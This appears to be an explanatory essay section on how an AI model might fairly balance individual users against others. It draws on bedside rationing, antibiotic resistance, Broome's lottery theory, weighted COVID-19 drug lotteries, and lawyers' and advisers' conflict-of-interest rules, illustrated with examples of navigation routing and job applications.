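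Some people who accept bedside rationing want to put conditions on it, and Samia Hurst and Marion Danis proposed six. Rationing should take place in a closed system, where patients who give something up can also benefit from what others give up. Doctors should attend to justice in general, respect individual differences, follow a consistent process and be explicit about what they are doing. Someone should also be able to review their decisions. Ubel (2007), in *Confessions of a bedside rationer*, praised the framework but concluded that it fell short when he tried to apply it to his own practice.

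The first of these conditions addresses a common worry about who benefits from the savings. A doctor who decides against an expensive scan may not know whether the money saved will pay for another patient's surgery or add to an insurer's profits.

A third view is that rules made away from the bedside should set the limits on care. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* (De Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues, 2021) discusses one version, called administrative gatekeeping. Doctors help write guidelines that limit expensive care and then do everything they can for each patient within those guidelines. A patient may still get less than the best treatment, but because of an agreed policy rather than one doctor's private decision.

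Sweden's national guidelines rank combinations of conditions and treatments from one to ten, using three principles in order of importance: human dignity, need and solidarity, and cost-effectiveness. The guidelines aren't binding, and 86% of the 328 doctors surveyed for *Clinical Priority Setting and Decision-Making in Sweden* (Drees, Krevers and colleagues, 2021) said they could often or very often make clinical decisions independently. Only 36% knew the three principles well, so even a long-established public rule may be unfamiliar to many of the people meant to apply it.

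Rules can also miss what matters about a particular patient. In *They Are Not Going to Be Happy*, a study of how a Dutch academic hospital decides who has surgery first, one doctor called standard urgency scores "far too rough, far too simplistic." Doctors there recognized that their decisions could be inconsistent between patients, but they blamed practical constraints, such as too few recovery beds, and resisted more standardized tools.

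### A code that asks for both

The American Medical Association's *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022) says that a doctor's primary obligation is the well-being of individual patients. It also asks doctors to manage shared resources prudently, and says the two obligations are compatible.

A doctor can be loyal to a patient and still conserve shared resources when treatments are about equally good. The AMA tells doctors to choose the treatment that uses fewer resources if the likely benefits and harms to the patient are similar. An AI assistant does something comparable when it divides drivers between two identical roads, because nobody has to give anything up.

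The AMA gives less guidance on a treatment that is somewhat better but far more expensive. If people still disagree about whether it is worthwhile, doctors should help resolve the disagreement, perhaps by consulting colleagues or an ethics committee. They should also tell patients when limited resources affect a decision.

Jon Tilburt calls this conflict "dual agency," because the doctor has to act for both the patient and society. *Addressing Dual Agency* argues that professional codes don't explain what to do when the two duties collide, and criticizes three common responses. Doctors who are "bunkering" act as if society's costs were not their problem. Those who are "bailing" see themselves as agents of society only. Those who are "balancing" try to serve both, without any definite way to do it.

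A developer that told its assistant to be loyal to each user and considerate of everyone else would be balancing in this sense. On roads A and B, the assistant couldn't tell from that instruction whether to aim for the user equilibrium, with half the drivers on B, or the system optimum, with three quarters there. Someone has to decide how large a loss to one driver is acceptable for a given gain to others.

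### What doctors say and what they do

Most US doctors side with Levinsky when asked about their principles. *Views of US physicians about controlling health care costs* (Tilburt et al., 2013) reports a 2012 survey mailed to 3,897 doctors, of whom 2,556 replied. Of those who replied, 78% agreed that they should be devoted solely to their patients' best interests, even if that is expensive, and 85% disagreed that they should sometimes deny a patient a beneficial but costly service because others need the resources more.

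In the same survey, however, 53% of the doctors said that within the past six months, because of cost to the health system, they had withheld a service that would have been best for a patient. They most often withheld prescription drugs and MRI scans. Most of those who rationed care did so less than once a month.

The word "ration" itself puts doctors off. The researchers randomly gave each doctor one of three versions of a statement about daily patient care. Among doctors who saw the version with "wise financial resource stewardship", 88% agreed that it was part of their responsibility, but only 22% of those who saw the version with "ration" said the same of rationing. *Context and scale* proposes avoiding the word and describing each decision specifically, because the argument over rationing obscures what people disagree about. For the same reason, a developer could get misleading answers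 by asking users whether they support "efficient routing" without mentioning that some of them would arrive later.

In a survey of 656 general internists in Norway, Switzerland, Italy and the United Kingdom, 56% said they rationed care. The criterion they mentioned most often was a small expected benefit (82%), but 70% mentioned a patient being over 85. Doctors who make these decisions individually can therefore use criteria that many patients would dispute.

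*Are physicians willing to ration health care* (Strech, Persad and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 surveys from eight countries. The share of doctors willing to accept rationing ranged from 9% to 94%, depending on the question. The highest figure was the 94% of English general practitioners who agreed that patients should know that not every need can be met. The lowest was the 9% of Dutch doctors who disagreed that a good doctor's prime concern is their own patients, even if this makes the use of scarce resources less efficient. Neither question was directly about whether the doctor would withhold a treatment.

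Strech and colleagues conclude that doctors are quite willing to consider costs but reluctant to withhold beneficial care. Many would rather someone else set the limits. In one US survey the researchers reviewed, 70% of neurologists said that any rationing decisions should be made away from the bedside.

### What patients hear about it

Many doctors who ration care don't always tell the patient. In a Dutch survey by de Ruijter and colleagues, 64% of 203 hospital doctors had prescribed a cheaper treatment when a more effective one was available. Among those who answered a question about disclosure, 12% always told the patient and 24% never did. Yet 73% of all participants agreed that doctors should explain cost considerations when they withhold a treatment. Only 18% of the doctors contacted completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not be typical.

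*Bedside rationing by general practitioners* (Lauridsen, Norup and Rossel, 2008) surveyed 330 Danish doctors about two imaginary patients, one with high blood pressure and one with high cholesterol. Nearly all considered it relevant to weigh a drug's quality against its cost to the health system. When the choice involved a drug's effectiveness, 55% of those doctors would tell the patient that they were weighing it against the system's costs, while 85% would tell the patient about the trade-off if the patient had to pay.

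Among the doctors who wouldn't mention the system's costs, 68% said their main reason was that the information wouldn't be useful to the patient. Only 9% mainly cited lack of time, and 8% not wanting a discussion. But a patient who knows about a better drug can ask for it, object or perhaps pay for it. A driver who knows that road A is faster can use that information even more easily.

Patients mostly say they want to be told about rationing. In *Preferences for disclosure* (2004), an internet survey, 71% of respondents generally favored telling patients explicitly, and support ranged from 63% to 89% across specific cases. When researchers interviewed 31 patients in Britain, nearly all wanted to know how money affected their care, although one who had been told regretted it.

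Open conversations about rationing can be painful and can strain trust. Doctors in *Rationing cancer treatment* described angry and disappointed patients, some of whom asked, "Can I trust you? I know I'm not getting the best treatment." But an honest doctor can answer that question, while a patient who discovers a hidden decision has been misled as well as refused the best treatment. An assistant that tells a driver it is suggesting a slower road is unlikely to cause this much distress, since the driver loses a few minutes and can still choose the faster one.

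### Antibiotics

Antibiotic prescribing is the closest medical parallel to crowding. A prescription may help one patient, but each use also gives resistant bacteria a chance to spread, which makes the drugs less effective for everyone. *Using a decision support tool to reduce inappropriate antibiotic use* cites an estimate that drug-resistant infections could kill about two million people a year by 2050.

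*Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* expresses the conflict in two inequalities. Let b be the benefit of the drug to the patient, c its cost to the patient and E the total harm that the added resistance does to other people. Overuse occurs when

b − c > 0, but b − c − E < 0.

The patient gains from taking the drug, but society as a whole loses. Similarly, when the driver in an earlier example switched from road B to road A, other drivers lost slightly more time in total than that driver saved.

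According to *The international dimensions of antimicrobial resistance*, doctors became gatekeepers for antibiotics because choosing the right drug requires training, not to protect other people, and most still see protecting their current patients as their main duty. A doctor who isn't sure whether an infection is bacterial therefore has a reason to prescribe antibiotics just in case. *Antimicrobial stewardship* describes Swedish doctors who knew about resistance but were still mainly concerned with the patient they were treating. That patient could become seriously ill this week, while the harm from one more prescription is uncertain and falls on people the doctor will probably never meet.

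Refusing to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold involves no conflict, because antibiotics don't work against viruses and the refusal serves both the patient and everyone else. The decision is harder when the drug probably would help, or when the doctor can't tell whether it would.

Delayed prescribing is a compromise for uncertain cases. The doctor asks the patient to wait and watch the symptoms before starting the antibiotic, and studies have found that this reduces antibiotic use. It resembles telling a driver that route A may be faster but asking them to try route B, because both the patient and the driver can still switch to the other option if they need it.

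Swiss doctors in *Qualitative study on doctors’ perceived barriers and facilitators* strongly opposed leaving this decision to patients, partly because patients may misjudge their own symptoms. That objection hardly applies to route advice, because people don't need medical training to decide whether four minutes matter to them on a given morning.

Patients are often sympathetic to the collective aim. *Patient and public understanding of antimicrobial resistance*, a review of interview studies, found strong support for putting society's health first, though some participants feared that vulnerable people would be denied treatment they needed. Participants in a Greek study doubted that people would act together for a common purpose. People may also accept less when they are ill than they say they would in interviews, just as the Enschede commuters accepted fewer detours on the road than in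 a survey.

Treating antibiotic resistance as the overuse of a shared resource can be too simple. *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* (Jamrozik and Heriot, 2022) warns that this approach and programs to limit antibiotic use can lead to policies that are too narrow or defeat their own purpose. Crowded roads are easier to manage in one respect, because traffic clears by evening and drivers can take turns on the faster road from day to day, while resistance can harm patients years after the prescription.

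*Barriers to the widespread adoption of diagnostic artificial intelligence* proposes that conflict between the interests of individual patients and society could discourage people from using AI to guide antibiotic prescriptions. It cites ethical concerns about systems that put the greatest good for the majority above individual needs. A patient who wants the surest cure has reason to avoid such a system, even if everyone would be better off if it were widely used. Similarly, if an assistant sometimes sends drivers to road B, they could switch to a rival that always recommends the fastest road.

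### How an assistant differs from a doctor

Doctors usually have far more information about the person they are advising than an AI assistant does. They can examine a patient, ask questions and notice when a standard rule would do unusual harm. An assistant may be told only that someone wants to get to the airport. It can ask whether the trip is urgent but can't easily check the answer, and if everybody learned to say yes, road A would fill up again.

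Doctors also work under public codes and in institutions where patients can seek a second opinion or make a complaint. A driver can open another navigation app, but that doesn't require anyone to explain the first app's recommendation or correct a faulty policy. To give users similar recourse, a developer would have to publish its policy and create a way for them to request an explanation or correction.

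An assistant can be more consistent than doctors because it can apply the same odds to every driver, even though the draw sends them to different roads. This largely answers Sulmasy's objection about unequal care, provided the odds really are the same. But a bad rule in a popular assistant affects a whole city at once, while the harm from one doctor's bad judgment is limited to that doctor's patients.

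A navigation app can also check whether a sacrifice helps anyone. Google measured speeds across whole cities when it changed its recommended routes, whereas a doctor rarely finds out where the savings from one cheaper prescription went. If the same drivers take turns on roads A and B, they come close to the closed system that Hurst and Danis wanted. But a chatbot that can't observe the roads can't check whether the sacrifice helps, and visitors who take the slow road once and never return don't get a turn on the faster one.

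The AMA's rule for equally good treatments applies to assistants with little change. Administrative gatekeeping may suit assistants even better than it suits doctors, since developers already write assistants' instructions outside any particular conversation. A developer could publish a limit on how much time a driver may lose and how often, and the assistant could otherwise do its best for each user. The assistant would then not have to decide in every conversation how much one person's time is worth.

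The surveys are a reason not to leave disclosure to case-by-case judgment. Most Dutch doctors agreed that patients deserve an explanation, yet few always gave one. An assistant doesn't face the time pressure of a full waiting room, and its developer can require it to mention the faster road every time.

Medicine is a weaker precedent for overriding what a user wants. Giving the last intensive-care bed to the patient who needs it most may prevent a death, while keeping road A clear saves other drivers a few minutes. A driver sent another way also gives up less than a patient refused the bed, but that makes the sacrifice easier to ask for. An assistant nearly always has time to ask a driver, whereas a doctor in an emergency may have no time to get a patient's agreement.

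## Whether a lottery or a rule can fairly decide who gets the less favorable advice

An assistant that keeps road A clear has to send three quarters of its drivers to road B, where the trip takes 60 minutes instead of 40. Drivers who accept this in principle can still ask why they should be the ones on B. The assistant could choose at random, or follow a rule such as giving the fast road to whoever needs it most. The philosopher John Broome developed a theory of fairness for choices like this, where several people want a good and only some can have it.

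### Equal claims, equal chances

In Broome's theory, a claim is a reason why others owe a good to a particular person. It can come from need, merit, a right or a debt of gratitude. Need alone isn't always enough. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion for dinner. They may have a claim on a neighbor they once helped, but hardly anyone else owes them an onion.

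Broome's central principle is that equal claims call for equal treatment. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a doctor who gives it to either treats them unequally. Broome accepts that the only perfectly fair act would be to give it to neither. But he regards fairness as one consideration among several, and thinks saving a life justifies some unfairness.

If two patients need the same kidney, flipping a coin makes the choice between them less unfair. One still goes without, but both had the same chance of getting it. Broome calls this chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which suggests that it partly makes up for a claim the doctor can't meet. Other philosophers dispute this.

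### Does anyone owe a driver the fast road?

Drivers' claims to road A are weaker than patients' claims to a kidney. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, distinguishes goods that people have a right to from goods they are free to take, such as a casket that two people find washed up on a beach. Road A is more like the casket, because anyone may drive on it but nobody owes a particular driver an empty road.

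Drivers have a better claim to honest help, because they asked the assistant for advice and it offered to give some. The assistant can give every driver honest help, so it doesn't need a lottery for that. A driver who loses a draw for road A is still owed the truth about that road, and a misleading recommendation is still misleading even if a fair draw decides who gets it.

Drivers on B may also have a claim to a share of the time saved, since road A is fast only because they stay off it. If people who put equal work into producing something should share it equally, drivers who give up the same opportunity have a similar case for sharing the fast road. This argument doesn't apply to the two identical roads, where nobody gives anything up.

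### When some claims are stronger

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to algorithms that decide who gets a job interview or a place in a training program. They draw two conditions from it. People with stronger claims should have larger chances, and a stronger claim should not completely override a weaker one. A draw that meets both conditions is a weighted lottery. In its simplest form, person i wins with probability

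cᵢ / C,

where cᵢ is the strength of that person's claim and C is the sum of all the claims in the draw. If two people have claims of 0.6 and 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and their chances are two thirds and one third.

If there are several places, the winner of each round leaves the draw and the others enter the next round. Suppose three people with claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 compete for two places. Their chances of getting one are about 92%, 78% and 29%. The first person's claim is twice as strong as the second's, but the first person is only about 1.2 times as likely to get a place. The chances become less proportional to the claims as the number of places grows.

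Choosing the people with the strongest claims requires knowing how strong the claims are. Jain and colleagues tested how well an algorithm could judge this, using data on 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland. They imagined a training program with room for a quarter of them, meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Of the quarter the algorithm rated at highest risk, only 63.3% stayed out of work that long.

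The researchers then gave half of the places to the people at highest risk and drew lots for the other half among people near the cutoff. The success rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points. People just above and just below a cutoff are hard to tell apart, so drawing lots among them lowers the success rate only slightly.

Jain and colleagues are also concerned about people who get the worse option everywhere. Suppose four services each have to give a quarter of their users a worse option. If all four use the same ranking, the same quarter of users get the worse option every time, but if each service draws lots independently, only about 0.4% of users get it from all four.

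### Ignoring good reasons and bad ones

A lottery can ignore differences that matter. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. A weighted lottery might give the second person a chance of one in a thousand, and Hooker doesn't see why anyone should risk the first person's life even that much. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, because it would be so unfair if the second person won that giving the medicine to the dying person is fairer. Drawing lots only near the cutoff, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

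Saunders thinks lotteries are for breaking ties between equal claims, and two patients' claims to a kidney aren't equal if one needs it more urgently. Peter Stone also holds that stronger claims should come first, while Broome thinks that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have a chance. An assistant knows so little about most drivers that it has to treat nearly all of their claims as equal, so it can use a lottery on either view.

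Stone (2010) writes in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that every argument for deciding by lot depends on the lottery's "sanitizing effect," meaning that it makes no use of reasons, good or bad. *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones. A coin flip to decide which driver gets the worse advice ignores that one of them is taking a child to the hospital, but it also keeps the developer from favoring its advertisers' customers. A developer could exclude most of the bad reasons and still act on most of the good ones by making an exception for emergencies and drawing lots among everyone else.

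### Is losing a fair draw any consolation?

Saunders believes that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, disagrees. He imagines several hungry people and one can of food. If everyone first gets a can opener and one person then gets the can, each person has reason to take the opener. But the people who end up without the can have gained nothing from the opener, and Henning thinks a chance may be like the opener. Someone with a 50% prospect of rescue doesn't also have a valuable chance on top of that prospect.

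The review of Stone's book describes a related objection that Stone develops from work by David Wasserman. If a chance at a kidney made up for not getting one, the losers should get a greater chance than the winner. But nobody can give one patient the kidney and the others a greater chance of getting it.

Piller thinks these objections rest on a misreading of Broome. On Piller's reading, an equal chance doesn't have to be worth anything to the loser. It matters because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, even when the results are unequal. This seems the stronger defense, because it explains why a rigged draw is unfair even to a patient who would have lost a fair one.

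Wasserman's objection is much weaker when people make the same choice repeatedly. A driver who gets the slow road on Monday can be given a better chance of the fast one on Tuesday, or even guaranteed it.

### Twenty days on two roads

Suppose a thousand people drive to work on 20 days and the assistant sends a quarter of them to A each day. With rotation, everyone gets five fast days and 15 slow ones, a total of 1,100 minutes. If the assistant draws lots every morning, the average is the same, but the probability that a driver never gets the fast road is

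(3/4)²⁰ ≈ 0.003.

About three of the thousand drivers therefore get no fast days and spend 1,200 minutes on the road, while about 14 get ten or more and spend at most 1,000 minutes. Only a fifth of the drivers get exactly five fast days.

Over 200 days, drivers' shares of fast days come closer together, but the typical gap between a driver's total and the average grows from 39 minutes to about two hours. This is small compared with a total of 11,000 minutes, but rotation avoids it altogether.

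Broome's theory favors rotation here. A lottery is second best, for goods that people can't share, and drivers can share a fast road over time. Saunders makes the same point about two people who use one parking space on alternate days. A lottery is more useful for visitors who drive through the city once. If the rotation started every newcomer on B, tourists would always get the slow road, but a draw would give them the same one-in-four chance of that as everyone else.

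Rotation also doesn't make the days equally valuable. A driver could get A on a quiet Tuesday and B on the morning of a job interview.

The average trip also takes 55 minutes if the assistant always sends the quarter of drivers who live in one neighborhood to A. A driver who imagined having an equal chance of being anyone in the city would have no reason to prefer rotation. Saunders raises this problem for the economist John Harsanyi, who based ethics on that kind of impartial choice. By the same reasoning, a school could always admit a white child over an equally qualified Black one. Saunders answers that real people already know who they are, and those who have no chance can reasonably reject the rule. The argument that drivers would choose the shortest average trip in advance therefore supports sending some drivers to B, but it doesn't justify sending the same ones every day.

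### Need, generosity, money and speed

Giving the fast road to the drivers who need it most would do the most good, but the assistant usually has to rely on drivers to say how urgent their trips are. One solution is to limit how often they can ask. Each driver could mark two of the 20 trips as urgent and get road A on those days, while the assistant chooses the other three fast days. Everyone still gets five fast days, and nobody gains by exaggerating, because each urgent trip uses up one of the five. The system would fail on a snowy morning if more than 250 drivers marked their trips as urgent.

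Asking for volunteers respects people's choices, and someone who freely gives up the fast road can't easily complain of unfair treatment. But the same generous people may volunteer every day, while others benefit and never take the slow road. An assistant could reduce this problem by no longer asking people who have already done their share.

An auction gives the good to whoever will pay most. Saunders notes that the winner's payment can compensate the loser, and he finds this most defensible when neither person has a right to the good, as with the casket. Suppose each driver on A pays €3 and each driver on B gets €1. With 250 drivers on A and 750 on B, the payments balance. Taking A instead of B then costs €4 and saves 20 minutes, which is worthwhile for anyone who values their time at more than €12 an hour. If a quarter of drivers value it that highly, everyone is better off than at the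 user equilibrium.

Saunders objects that people start with unequal amounts of money. A cleaner who will lose a day's pay for arriving late may need the fast road more than a lawyer does and still be unable to outbid her. Compensation reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it, because the lawyer can buy the fast road every day.

First come, first served is the easiest rule to run. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* describes how some US states distributed a scarce COVID-19 drug this way or on request. There is usually nothing admirable about being first, so Saunders thinks the rule is fair mainly when it works as a natural lottery, with everyone equally likely to arrive first. This is roughly true of two strangers looking for a table on the same evening, but less true of parents seeking school places, because some hear about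 the places earlier and have more time to apply.

### A lottery for scarce COVID-19 drugs

In the spring of 2020, hospitals run by the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center didn't have enough of the drug remdesivir. *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (White, McCreary and colleagues, 2022) describes how 21 of these hospitals used a weighted lottery to allocate 55 courses of treatment among 93 eligible patients over 24 days.

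Patients from disadvantaged neighborhoods had their chances raised by 25%, as did frontline workers such as bus drivers and grocery store employees. The hospitals halved the chances of patients whom doctors expected to die within a year from another condition. They later did the same for patients on ventilators, after evidence emerged that the drug helped them less. If the basic chance was 50%, a nurse's aide from a disadvantaged neighborhood had a chance of

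50% × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 75%.

Staff then drew a number from 1 to 100, and the patient got the drug if the number was 75 or lower. The staff who ran the draw didn't know the patients' demographic details.

The hospitals allocated all 55 courses. The weights raised the average chance of winning from 47% to 60% for frontline workers and from 48% to 57% for patients from disadvantaged neighborhoods. The lottery awarded the drug to 61% of Black patients and 59% of white patients. In The New York Times' *Who Gets the Covid 19 Vaccine First*, White says that patients accepted the results even when they lost, and speculates that this was because the hospitals were so transparent. This is encouraging, but it is the impression of someone who helped design the lottery. The losers also couldn't take the drug anyway, whereas a driver can ignore the advice and take road A.

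*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger lottery in the same health system, which had 450 doses of a preventive drug for 10,834 patients with severely weakened immune systems. The planners rejected first come, first served because they expected it to worsen existing inequalities. They entered every eligible patient automatically, and entered those from the most disadvantaged neighborhoods twice. Patients from those neighborhoods won 29% of the doses, compared with about 17% in simulated draws without the extra entries.

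But only 125 of the 450 lottery winners received the drug. 181 declined it, and staff couldn't reach 86. Among the winners, 29% of white patients received it, but only three of the 41 Black patients did. Staff reached fewer of the Black patients by phone, fewer of those they reached agreed to the treatment, and more turned out to be ineligible. Many patients who refused also mentioned the cost, because the drug was free but the injection might not be. So an equal chance in the draw doesn't guarantee an equal chance of benefiting.

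The lottery ended up deciding mainly who was offered the drug first. New doses arrived about every two weeks, and within a few months the health system had offered the drug to everyone in the group. Losing the first draw still meant waiting during a pandemic, but it was closer to waiting for a turn on the fast road than to missing out on the only available kidney.

### The drivers who trust the assistant

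A lottery or rota can also formally treat all drivers alike and still burden some more than others, because some follow the advice more often. Suppose a developer needs 90 drivers on a slower road each day. Of the 400 drivers it can ask, 100 trust the assistant and follow 90% of its suggestions, while 300 are skeptical and follow 30%. The developer could choose whom to ask in three ways.

| Policy | Slow trips per trusting driver in 20 days | Slow trips per skeptical driver in 20 days |
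|---|---|---|
| Ask those most likely to agree | 18 | 0 |
| Ask everyone equally often | 9 | 3 |
| Give everyone the same number of slow trips | 4.5 | 4.5 |

All three policies put 90 drivers a day on the slower road. The first takes the fewest requests, 100 a day, so an algorithm built to get results with as few requests as possible would choose it. The algorithm can end up exploiting trusting drivers just by predicting who will comply, even if nobody intends it.

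The effect could also grow over time. Each detour a driver accepts is evidence that they will accept another, so the algorithm would give drivers who cooperate early more and more of the detours. Jain and colleagues describe a similar pattern in which people who do well in an early decision become more likely to do well in later ones.

To give everyone the same number of slow trips, the assistant must ask skeptical drivers to take the slow road on 15 days out of 20 and trusting drivers on only five. The skeptics might find this annoying and start to refuse more often. The assistant also needs data on which road each driver took, and a chatbot usually doesn't have that.

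Drivers without a second source are in a similar position. Someone who knows the city or checks another app can see that A is faster and take it, much as people in the mixed groups learned to take the road the AI agents avoided. A newcomer with one app will stay on B. If the assistant tells everyone that A is faster, newcomers can at least make the same choice as locals.

Users who don't pay for the assistant could also lose out. Suppose the developer reserves road A for subscribers, who make up a quarter of drivers, and keeps their fees. Free users are no worse off than at the user equilibrium, but they get nothing for keeping road A clear for subscribers. In the variant where road B takes 110 minutes, free users sent to B would have longer trips than with no coordination, so that subscribers could have faster ones.

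## Advising rivals who want the same prize

When people compete for a fixed number of prizes, advice can change who wins but not how many people win. If 100 applicants for 10 places all get equally good help from an assistant, each still has a 10% chance on average. If only 50 get help, and it raises their chances to 14%, they take seven places on average, leaving three for the other 50, whose chances fall to 6%. Crowded roads are different because moving some drivers to another road can shorten the average trip.

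Each applicant still has good reason to ask for help. When few applicants use the same assistant, its help to one of them comes mainly at the expense of people who don't use it. As more applicants use it, more of the loss falls on its other users. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants use the same assistant, and a tip it gives to one of them raises that person's chance by 5 percentage points. The other 99 applicants lose those 5 points between them. If they lose equally, about 3 of the points come from the assistant's other users.

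### Filling places that would stay empty

Sending applicants to different vacancies gets more of them hired only if it fills jobs that would otherwise stay empty. Suppose two hospitals each have 10 equally good nursing jobs, and all 100 applicants are qualified. If 96 apply to the first hospital and four to the second, only 14 people get jobs. Sending six of the 96 to the second hospital fills all 20. The six who move are certain to get jobs, and the chances of those who stay rise from 10.4% to 11.1%.

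A loyal assistant would keep going, because the second hospital still offers each new applicant a better chance. It would stop when 50 people had applied to each hospital and everyone had a 20% chance. These further moves make the chances more equal but don't create any more jobs. If people can easily apply to both hospitals, the assistant doesn't need to divide them, although each hospital then has to read 100 applications instead of 50.

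### Equal effort, confidentiality and no favorites

An assistant can serve each rival properly even when only one can win. It owes them equal effort, so it shouldn't write a more careful cover letter for one applicant than for another because that applicant asked first or works for one of the developer's customers. A developer can openly sell subscribers a better model, but it shouldn't secretly give some users worse help than others on the same plan.

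Rivals who get equal effort from an assistant won't necessarily get equal results. Someone with ten years of experience will probably still beat someone with one year. The assistant should present each of them well without trying to even out their chances.

Confidentiality matters most when rivals reveal their plans. Suppose two users want the same house, and one tells the assistant that she could pay up to €420,000. If the assistant advised the other user to bid €421,000, it would be using the first user's information against her. Chatbots normally can't see other users' conversations, which gives them an advantage over a human adviser, who can't forget what the first client said.

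A developer that wants to coordinate its users gives up some of this separation. To divide nurses between hospitals, the assistant needs to know how many have applied to each. A total of 50 reveals almost nothing about any one nurse, but a count of two bidders for a house tells each of them that there is exactly one rival. (If the assistant advised both bidders to keep their offers low, it would also raise the problem of price coordination among competitors.)

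### What lawyers, property agents and investment advisers may do

Human advisers face the same conflict, and their professions handle it differently. Lawyers in most US states follow some version of the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, which covers conflicts between current clients. State laws govern dual agency, in which a property agent acts for both buyer and seller. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment advisers and published an interpretation of their duties in 2019.

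| Adviser | Situation | May the adviser serve both? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | One client makes a claim against the other in the same lawsuit | No, even if both agree |
| Lawyer | Both clients want to buy the same company | Only with informed consent, confirmed in writing |
| Lawyer | The clients are business competitors with unrelated cases | Usually, without asking |
| Property agent | The clients are the buyer and seller of the same house | Not in Florida; in California, if both agree |
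| Investment adviser | Several clients want shares in a limited issue | Yes, with a fair and disclosed way of sharing them |

Even with consent, the ABA rule lets lawyers continue only if they reasonably believe they can represent each client competently and diligently. It is hard to say when two clients are close enough rivals to need protection. Gillers (2020), in *"Directly Adverse" Means Directly Adverse*, imagines two clients who ask one law firm to help them bid for identical parcels of land. He sees no conflict if there are 50 parcels and 100 bidders, but thinks the firm needs both clients' consent if there are only three parcels.

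If all bidders have equal chances, one client's win lowers the other's chance by about one percentage point in both auctions. That chance falls from 50.5% to 49.5% when there are 50 parcels, and from 3% to 2%, a loss of one third, when there are three. Gillers's distinction therefore makes sense only if the proportional loss matters more than the absolute one.

He also distinguishes between kinds of help. A firm can describe the bidding process in general terms to two companies that want the same defense contract, and neither could credibly feel betrayed. But if it prepares both bids, it is working to defeat each client on the matter that client hired it for. Similarly, an assistant can explain to any number of people how admissions work, but the conflict is more serious when it helps two people decide how much to bid for the same house.

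Separate conversations wouldn't satisfy the lawyers' rule. Gillers explains that one lawyer's conflict generally extends to the whole firm, so assigning each client a different lawyer doesn't remove it. Two copies of the same assistant resemble two lawyers in one firm, although the copies may share no information.

Applying the rule strictly to assistants would be impractical. Before helping someone apply for a job, the assistant would need to find every other user who wanted the same job and get their consent. If it instead refused to help, applicants with well-connected parents or paid coaches would keep their advantage. Gillers wants a narrow rule for lawyers partly because a broad one denies clients the lawyer of their choice.

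Rules for property agents focus on what an agent may reveal. In California, an agent who represents both sides of a sale needs the seller's permission to tell the buyer that the seller would accept less than the asking price, and the buyer's permission to tell the seller that the buyer would pay more. Buyers and sellers have opposed interests in the price, though they aren't competing for the same house. The same duty of confidentiality extends easily to an assistant that advises two bidders.

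Investment advisers offer the most useful model for prizes that, unlike a job or a house, can be divided. If three clients want 600, 900 and 500 shares but the adviser can get only 1,000, it can give each client half of what they asked for. The SEC's interpretation doesn't require this method, but advisers have to disclose how they allocate opportunities so that clients can consent to any conflict. When an adviser combines several clients' orders, a common practice is to charge everyone the average price. If it buys half the shares at $20 and half at $21, each client pays $20.50 a share, so nobody gains from having their order filled first.

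### Should the assistant mention the competition?

People who use a popular assistant can guess that some of their rivals use it too, but they may not realize how similar the advice is. If a student asks whether an opening story will make her essay stand out, and the assistant tends to suggest that story to everyone, it has to tell her so to answer honestly. This reveals nothing about any other user, because it concerns the assistant's own habits.

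Telling her that a particular classmate is applying for the same scholarship would breach the classmate's confidence. Lawyers sometimes face this problem too. Gillers describes a lawyer whose client asked her to keep its planned bid for a company secret. Shortly before the announcement, another of her clients, which had hired a different lawyer for the bid, said that it would bid for the same company. She couldn't have asked the second client for informed consent without revealing the first client's plan.

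In *Chris E. Maling vs. Finnegan, Henderson, Farabow, Garrett & Dunner, LLP* (2015), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered the case of an inventor whose law firm also represented a competitor. Chris Maling had hired the firm's Boston office to patent a screwless pair of eyeglasses. The Washington office was working on similar patents for a Japanese company, and nobody told him. Maling said he had invested millions of dollars in his product and wouldn't have if he had known. He also alleged the firm filed the competitor's applications faster than his.

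The court ruled against Maling. He and the Japanese company were seeking different patents, and both got them. But if the two inventions had been so alike that only one client could get a patent, the firm would have had to tell both clients and get their consent, or withdraw.

That is a sensible minimum for a law firm, but Maling's complaint shows why a client might want to know more. An entrepreneur who asks an assistant whether a business idea is original could make the same costly mistake. The assistant can't reveal other users' plans, but it can warn that it may have suggested similar ideas to other people.

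### When every cover letter is well written

Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs, show what happens when many rivals get writing help. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for a particular job with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined about 5.8 million bids in two job categories, where the average job attracted 51 bids.

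Letters written with the tool matched the job descriptions much more closely. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but the researchers consider this only suggestive. The share of jobs that employers filled stayed about the same, so there is no sign that the tool led to more hiring.

Employers also gave less weight to a well-tailored letter. The link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so even workers who tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers relied more on workers' reputation on the site, which Cui and colleagues suggest may favor established workers over newcomers.

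Equal help can therefore change who wins without changing the average chance of winning. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before AI writing tools spread, a noticeably better-tailored application on the same site helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Employers valued tailoring because it took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to do the job well.

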